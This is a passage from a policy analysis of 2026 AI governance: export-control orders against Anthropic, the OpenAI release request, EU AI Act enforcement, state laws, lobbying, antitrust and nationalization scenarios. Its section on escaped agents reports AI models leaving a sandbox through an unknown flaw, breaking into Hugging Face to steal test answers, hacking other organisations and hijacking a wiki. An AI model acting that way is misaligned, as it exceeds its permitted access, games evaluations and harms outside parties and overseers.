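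It is unclear whether the shutdown made anyone safer. Anthropic repeated the reported test on other models and found that several less capable ones identified the same flaws. One part of the report also demonstrated how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Nearly all the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious reason to play down the problem, and the government has published nothing that would let outsiders check Sacks's much graver description. The shutdown also harmed security, because organisations using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems lost it for two weeks or more.

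### How the letter worked and whether it was legal

Commerce normally controls exports through public lists of goods and technologies, and changing them can involve a long rule-making process. It can avoid this by sending an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect at once. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told Congress in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to approve these letters. Lutnick could therefore act without persuading anyone outside Commerce.

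Lutnick cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

The main legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. If a student in Toronto asks Fable to correct an essay, the model's trained parameters stay on a server and only the corrected essay crosses the border. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no underlying technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover remote access.

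The government could reply that access to a model is almost as good as a copy, because foreign developers can copy its abilities by training their own models on its answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive, because the export rules do not follow that reasoning for source code. Engineers can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export.

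The order's breadth is another problem, because the power concerning military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. EFF, a digital rights group, also objects on free speech grounds. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that code is a form of speech.

Rozenshtein still considers the government's authority plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and software for cyberattacks can be one, so some of a model's answers might be covered. This argument supports a ban on certain answers much better than a ban on every foreign user. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought Lutnick's letter was so poorly drafted that it might not cover access through a chatbot. If it didn't, Anthropic could legally have left Fable running.

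No court ruled on Commerce's letter. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned. Commerce can therefore send another such letter with no existing ruling against it.

### The request to OpenAI and the August framework

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", but OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to the approved partners on June 26. On July 8 Axios reported that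 the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

In early August, officials finished the framework required by Executive Order 14409. They discussed it with more than ten AI companies at the White House on August 4 but refused to publish it. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters to themselves. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and whether developers could still share models with other governments.

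### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration has created such a system without admitting it. He says no single step created it, but the government now sets the standards for powerful models, decides who gets early access and determines when a company may release them.

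OpenAI did wait for permission, as it would have under licensing. A real licensing system would also penalise a developer that went ahead without permission, and the best evidence of such a penalty comes from Kessler. When a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A review is hardly voluntary if the official who controls exports warns companies not to skip it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly says in a Chinese news report, 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, that a developer has no room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

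There is also evidence against Conner's description. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic received its letter, so OpenAI might have agreed without the threat. Companies also have ordinary reasons to stay in the "good graces" of a government that buys their products. Developers of open models need no permission under the framework. Conner gives no example of a company that suffered for skipping the review, and Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the release.

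Anthropic's experience suggests that the system is worse for developers than licensing in one respect. A company with a licence usually knows which conditions it must meet and gets a hearing before it loses the licence. Anthropic cooperated with the tests, released the model and lost it three days later. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June order may have been legitimate, but he objects to the lack of public rules. In his example, officials could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

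Conner is right that large developers whose closed models are good at hacking now have good reason to wait for approval. But the requirement depends on a threat that no court has examined. If a developer sued and won, the system, which is officially voluntary, could become voluntary in practice too. A licensing law passed by Congress would be much harder to challenge.

### The five tests

| Test | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Supply-chain risk designation |
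|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company comply? | Yes, under protest | Yes, reluctantly | No, it kept both limits |
| Did the outcome change? | The models went offline and returned with a stricter filter, but the safety gain is uncertain | The broad launch came about two weeks late, with no public evidence of greater safety | The Pentagon began replacing Claude, but Anthropic's policy did not change |
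| How long did it take? | Less than five hours | OpenAI agreed before the launch | Ten days from ultimatum to removal order |
| Did it last? | Controls ended after 18 days, while Anthropic's promises continue | The limit lasted about two weeks | One designation remains in force |
| Was it lawful and reviewable? | Doubtful, and no court ruled | There was no order to challenge | One court struck down a designation and another upheld one |

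The request to OpenAI is the hardest to judge on the last test, because a company that agrees to an informal request has no order to appeal and the public has no document to read. Officials may prefer requests for this reason, especially after an order like Lutnick's has shown what they can do to a company that refuses. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules.

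The designation received far more review than the June letter. Anthropic got two courts to examine the government's reasons, and Lin showed that some of them were weak. She temporarily blocked the designation in March, but her final decision came almost six months after the designation was made. A shutdown of that length would badly damage a developer whose models become outdated within months.

### Why a letter worked in hours

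An antitrust agency must usually prove its case before a company has to change anything. The June letter worked faster mostly because Anthropic had to obey first and could argue afterwards. Antitrust orders can also work quickly once the case has been proved and the appeals are over. Apple changed its American App Store rules within days of the contempt ruling.

Lutnick's demand was also simple to carry out and check. Anthropic ran both models on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled, so it could cut off everyone at once, and any customer could see whether it had. Judge Mehta's order against Google, by contrast, requires years of supervision because Google must keep running its search business but change how it does so.

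Anthropic and Google also had very different incentives. In terms of the deterrence formula, Anthropic's penalty for defiance was severe, likely and immediate, while it stood to gain only a few more weeks of sales. It could keep selling its other models if it complied. It had also recently filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so a criminal case would have come at a very bad time. Google would have lost far more by selling Chrome.

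A letter can therefore stop a company quickly, but it is much less useful for making a company do something complicated. The Pentagon tried to get Anthropic to supply Claude on new terms and failed. If Commerce had ordered Anthropic to make Fable impossible to misuse, Anthropic could not have done so by midnight, and perhaps not at all.

### If a company refused

Anthropic could have left Fable running and asked a judge to suspend the order. It had good legal arguments and had already sued the Pentagon that year. But judges may be reluctant to overrule the executive on national security while a case is in progress. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the supply-chain designation during a military conflict, and described what Anthropic faced as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

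Anthropic would probably have failed if it had openly defied the order without a court's protection. Customers also reached its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the Commerce Department could have sent letters to those companies too. They would have had little reason to risk prosecution for Anthropic's sake. The government could also have charged Anthropic's executives or, in the extreme case, seized its computers. These steps would have taken longer than five hours, and a judge might have stopped them. The episode shows that a company with a great deal to lose will obey a doubtful order, but it is weaker evidence of how a company would act if it believed it had nothing to lose.

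### Unreleased and open-weight models

Export controls are a poor tool against a model that a developer uses only internally. A letter could bar the company's foreign employees from it, which would disrupt research, since AI developers rely heavily on foreign engineers. Rozenshtein notes that such a ban might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. But American employees could keep using and improving the model, because nothing would leave the country or reach a foreigner. A government worried about what a model might do inside the company would need a different law.

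Officials would also have to know that the model existed, so a developer that kept quiet about a dangerous internal model might never receive a letter. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launching it, and Anthropic chose to announce Mythos in April. The government learned of Fable's weakness only because another company tested the model after its release.

Before an American developer releases an open-weight model, Commerce could send it the same kind of letter, and the department's legal case would be stronger because the parameters themselves would be going abroad. After the release, an order cannot recall the copies, and export rules exempt some software that is already widely available. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials enforce them by tracking goods.

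Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American officials cannot order Moonshot or Alibaba to withhold a model. They could make it harder for American companies to use Chinese models, and have considered doing so, but this would not affect a hacker who had already downloaded one. When Anthropic repeated the test that led to the shutdown, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among the models that found the same flaws, and it stayed available while Fable was offline.

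## AI laws and their first enforcement

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The European law carries by far the largest penalties and has produced the first official inquiries, but by early December 2026 the European Commission had not fined a developer under it. The incidents behind those inquiries happened while the companies were testing their models, so it is disputed whether the law covers them.

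### What the EU AI Act requires

Every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material used to train it. Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of such models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

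The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google's parent company could owe up to about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

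The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these powers work. Inspectors can demand the same access as the developer's own employees, including to source code and trained parameters. They can make the developer switch off logs that would record their tests, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare a model for the next inspection. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight points to a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

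An urgent order of this kind could work nearly as fast as the American letter that shut down Fable in June. But the EU published its rules beforehand, and a developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts.

### The agents that escaped

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, and had put the models in an environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to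 the test.

Anthropic disclosed on July 31 that its models had hacked into three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). Google announced a similar incident with Gemini in September. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained about the OpenAI case: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

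If the investigations open on that schedule, they will start five or six months after the companies disclosed the incidents. A fine could then take more than a year, as it did in the Digital Markets Act cases against Apple and Google.

Failures to report incidents are a smaller matter but may be easier to prove. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI has since reported another case, discovered by outside researchers, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages to one another. The Commission would not tell reporters when it received that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident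 report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay".

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The code is more specific, setting deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting an incident, depending on its severity, followed by updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). These deadlines help only if the developer notices the incident.

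### Whether the law covers tests

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's authority rely on Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer sells it or puts it into service, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because the evaluation was internal and the model was unreleased. The European Commission itself tells the public that the Act does not cover research and development before release.

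The legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and innovation. But developers run their most demanding tests for dangerous AI abilities before release, so this reading of the law would exempt some of their riskiest activities.

The involvement of a real company, Hugging Face, is a weak argument for applying Article 2(8)'s exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as something a developer sets out to do outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its models inside one.

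The Commission has a better argument. It told Soares that a developer's duty to manage systemic risk runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum written before the incidents, explains that this can be consistent with the exemption because whether the Act covers a model is a separate question from how early the duties begin for a model it covers. If a developer eventually sells a model in Europe, officials can ask whether it managed the risks properly during development. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment.

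This argument is weaker for a model that the developer never sells. OpenAI says an internal research model that it never released was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on general sale by the time OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the Commission may have a stronger case over that model. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the Act might not require developers to report future ones.

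Pistillo also distinguishes testing a model from using it at work. A developer that gives a new model to its own programmers or lawyers has arguably put it into service, even if no customer sees it. But the Act's definition refers to use in the EU, so a company that used the model only in its California offices could argue that this part of the law does not apply to it. The Act also exempts models that serve only scientific research, and a developer might claim this exemption for a model that designs other models.

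Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest powers may not address the problem. It can stop a company from selling a model in Europe, but the company could still test it in America. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. He suggests that regulators consider requiring specific precautions, such as limits on internet access until the developer has fixed a safety problem.

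### Staff and political pressure

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when the enforcement powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting in October on models that escape their developers' control, according to the European Commission. The panel's advice helps, but it does not replace the people needed to run tests and write decisions that will hold up in court.

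The office has also had trouble getting access to models. KFGO reported in May that OpenAI had offered the EU access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos only in June, about two months after announcing it. The Commission could not fine anyone for refusing access at the time, so the next request will be a better test of its power.

Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Euronews (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement of the EU's AI rules as an attack on American commercial interests, as it did with the Digital Markets Act. The Commission fined Google in July despite such threats. But a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be based on newer and less certain law, so officials who wanted to avoid a dispute with the US would have a defensible legal reason to wait.

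### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the published documents described earlier, protects employees who report serious dangers, and makes large developers send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law therefore expressly covers internal use, which the European law leaves open to argument.

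New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state requires a licence.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
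| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | The Commission | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Power to keep a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

Even a company that barely exceeds SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. By Becker's formula, penalties of that size would deter only violations that bring in very little money. They could still matter if a public finding of guilt frightened customers or investors, or if a company committed many violations at once.

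The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its safety framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but also called the wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not take the dispute to court itself.

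The accusation also shows a weakness in SB 53. The law largely holds developers to promises they write themselves, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or writing more vaguely. Officials could specify what a framework must contain, but they would then need to know which safeguards work.

The reporting rules are narrow too. California, New York and Illinois, which has passed a similar law, define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the definition's four categories cover only incidents that have already harmed somebody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach clearly met all these conditions. Officials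 might need detailed information to tell whether a developer had to report an incident, but even a required report need contain little more than a date and a short summary.

### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration and its allies in the industry want one national policy instead of different rules in each state. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Supporters tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed.

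In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government has to persuade Congress to override it or a judge to strike it down.

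One possible argument in court is that a state unconstitutionally burdens commerce when its rules affect companies across the country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. A free speech claim may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies publish reports on how they handled controversial content, and SB 53 also requires companies to publish statements. But a court might well treat a report on whether a model can help someone make a weapon differently from a report on political speech, because it is closer to an ordinary product disclosure.

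Congress could still replace state laws with stricter federal ones. Shortly after the Hugging Face breach, two representatives, one from each party, proposed requiring developers to be able to slow or shut down any model costing at least $100 million to train. If Congress overrides state laws without adopting its own rules, American developers will face few binding safety duties at home beyond whatever the executive can impose by letter.

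### Italy and China

Italy's data protection authority was the first Western regulator to take a leading chatbot offline. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within a day and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. As with Google and Apple, the order changed the company's behaviour more than the fine did. The order improved privacy but had little to do with dangerous abilities.

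Since August 2023, China has in practice required approval before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under a technical standard, it should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model gives acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. Regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025, so the system has not prevented a large industry from growing. The rules mainly address what the public can read, especially about politics. They exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, which leaves the same gap for internal testing as the European exemption might. China's system is good evidence that a state can make AI developers wait for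 permission, but it provides little evidence about whether officials could recognise a model that might escape its developer's control.

### Promises to governments

Before these laws existed, governments mostly relied on promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, for instance, to have outsiders test their models for dangerous flaws and to protect their trained parameters from theft.

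Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into specific actions and gave companies credit for the actions that public information confirmed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their model parameters, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

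A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. Because a company has some reason not to describe its security in detail, it could score low and still have kept its promises. But the low scores do show that two years after the companies made these promises, neither the public nor most officials could tell whether the companies had kept them.

Later promises have also proved easy to delay or change. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the agreement. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, and doing so broke no law.

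Promises can still make a law easier to pass, as they did for SB 53. Companies may resist less when a law requires what they already claim to do.

### Money in politics

AI companies and their investors committed unusually large sums to the 2026 midterm campaign, mostly to oppose regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political committees whose main donors include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national regulation. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

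One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Such a campaign can deter other legislators from sponsoring AI bills, even if the candidate wins, by showing them the political risk. It can also backfire by making the candidate better known and giving him an opponent that is popular to run against.

The industry has had mixed success in opposing AI regulation. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. In New York, the legislature's version of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing,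 the governor negotiated penalties a tenth as large and removed the ban. But the industry did not stop either state from passing a law, and the Senate almost unanimously rejected its allies' attempt to override state laws.

It is hard to prove that money caused any of these results. New York's governor brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, but she could have done so because she sincerely wanted companies to face similar rules in both states. Election results are also hard to interpret. If a political committee supports 20 candidates who each already have a 90% chance of winning, on average 18 of them will win even if its advertising has no effect, and the committee can still claim a 90% success rate.

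Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that lobbying moved a policy away from the public interest. The changes to the RAISE Act are a promising case to investigate because both versions are public and the final one is clearly weaker. A convincing account would also need records of what the companies asked for and how the governor's staff responded.

### Antitrust and an agreed slowdown

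Competition law can also discourage companies from restraining themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Amodei also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety with each other. But Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

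On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to hold back products, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs need facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior. Companies also have a constitutional right to ask the government for regulation, even if it would hurt their competitors. Public essays alone therefore look like weak evidence, though private messages about release dates would be much stronger.

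The companies do have some reason to be careful. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A judge might also reject it from AI developers that agreed to delay their models, even if their fears were well founded.

Critics call the waiver a ruse that would let the leading companies protect their position. They can cite a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the large American car makers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled that year without admitting guilt. A slowdown could similarly save AI developers a great deal of money, since each spends heavily for fear that another will get ahead. But a financial benefit does not show that the safety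 concern is insincere, and Amodei asked for permission publicly.

The waiver's effect on competition would depend on what it covers. Developers that warn each other about a new way around their safeguards do little harm, and antitrust agencies have long accepted similar exchanges about cyberattacks. An agreement on when to release models, or on how much computing power to use, would be far more serious. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce survey in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

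A waiver would also leave the companies free to abandon the slowdown whenever it became expensive. If Congress ordered the slowdown instead, developers would not need to agree with one another, and officials could penalise any company that broke the rules.

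## Whether more capable AI would weaken the state's hold on its developers

No company has yet owned AI far stronger than anything its government could use, so there is no data on whether a state could restrain such a company. The evidence consists of arguments, scenarios and forecasts. Some forecasts are old enough to check, and events in 2026 tested several premises behind the scenarios.

### The case that the state keeps control

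Police can reach a frontier developer's staff and equipment, so the state's hold on the developer depends largely on when the government decides to act. Seth Herd expects governments to act once they see artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, as a source of power. They may be slow to worry about a system escaping human control, but they have long experience of keeping military advantages to themselves.

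In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He made the forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought no start-up could protect AGI from Chinese spies, and that officials would not leave a decisive weapon under the command of "a random CEO".

| What Aschenbrenner expected | Situation in early December 2026 |
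|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI that hacks critical systems, alarms Washington | Largely happened, with Anthropic's Mythos and the June shutdown |
| The leading developers merge, more or less voluntarily | They remain competitors with separate government contracts |
| Congress spends trillions on chips and power | Private investors still pay for most of both |
| A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site | No public sign of this |
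| The government has an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | None announced, but the deadline has not passed |

The existing state programmes are much more modest. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which companies and universities help turn government data into scientific discoveries (Beaumont, 2025, *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*). In October 2026 he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. The force will reach out to AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), which sounds more like consultation than a weapons programme.

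The forecast is hard to refute because Aschenbrenner allows for a project that resembles the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin. The Pentagon's 2026 contracts could count as an early stage of such a project. A fair test would be whether officials decide which models the companies train, and there is no public sign that they do.

The government might also act too late. In Aschenbrenner's account of the atomic bomb, Britain concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the full American effort began only nine months later, in December. Frontier developers now release several models in that much time.

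A more basic objection is that governments mostly leave electricity and steel to private industry, even though armies depend on them. They keep a bomber's design secret but not the method of making its metal. If AI likewise becomes dangerous only after much further work, a state can control the military applications and leave the developers alone. Aschenbrenner's forecast is more convincing if a model can plan and carry out an attack by itself, because then there is no later stage for the government to control.

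### Soft nationalization

Soft nationalization is a process in which a government increasingly directs AI developers without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three stages. Officials first demand information about models and computing clusters. Later they make some training runs and releases conditional on their approval. Finally they bring the developer into classified work and decide who gets scarce chips and electricity.

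A former engineer at a frontier developer, jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, describes many of the levers officials could use.

| Lever | What officials can do | American use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Require test results and reports on large training runs | A 2023 order required both until Trump revoked it in 2025; testing is now officially voluntary |
| Release | Delay a model or limit who may use it | The June letter to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI |
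| Purchasing | Set contract terms and exclude companies that refuse | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic |
| Chips, land and power | Change a company's place in the queue for chips and permits, or seize a data centre | No known use against a frontier developer |
| Staff | Require security clearances, or speed up and slow down visas | The June letter briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models |
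| Technical knowledge | Make one developer give another its data, methods or trained parameters | None known |
| Money and management | Offer loans or buy shares in return for board seats | Only proposals for AI developers, but the government owns part of the chipmaker Intel |

Most of these levers are better at holding a company back than helping a rival catch up. Officials could send the rival more chips, but jhallard thinks much of the most valuable knowledge exists only in researchers' heads. Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but jhallard says it still had not rejoined the frontier by early 2026.

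### Obstacles to full nationalization

In April 1952 President Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress could authorise a takeover of AI developers, but the Constitution would still require fair compensation. At late November's valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost more than $2.4 trillion, or about a third of annual federal spending. A frightened Congress might still pay that much, since it approved about $2.2 trillion of pandemic relief in March 2020.

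A government may find it harder to keep a developer's researchers than to pay for the company. jhallard imagines a government that forces a developer to retrain its model against its employees' principles. A few senior researchers resign, and those who stay stop working late. Investors become nervous, so the company struggles to pay for the chips it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats, adds security clearances and paperwork, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

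Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a partial test of this scenario. The company kept its very high valuation despite the Pentagon's designation and the June shutdown, but the government never forced it to retrain a model, which is what sets off the resignations in jhallard's story.

AI itself may remove this obstacle. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that engineers at some frontier developers say current models write most of the code for the next ones. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure. jhallard argues that a company that needs only 15 executives and a largely automated research department looks more like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments have decades of experience with. More capable AI could therefore strengthen the state's hold, if officials can still compel the executives.

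China could seize a developer more easily than the United States could, but it has less reason to. The Cairo Review points out that Beijing can already direct companies through licences, state contracts and access to computing power. By seizing a developer, it would risk losing the engineers and the competition that made its developers useful. According to the article, Beijing would probably take harsher measures if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, or during a crisis over Taiwan.

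### Dependence on the company's systems

A state that runs its army and ministries on one company's models may be afraid to punish that company, which would give the company a new form of structural power. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, addresses this danger by telling agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers. They must also ensure that no company can disable a system that American forces depend on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for essential work.

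The Pentagon has signed agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These agreements protect it well against dependence on any one company as long as the companies have similar abilities. If the second-best developer is three months behind the best, an agency that switches to it loses about three months of progress. If one company used its own AI to speed up its research and got two years ahead, the other seven would no longer be adequate substitutes.

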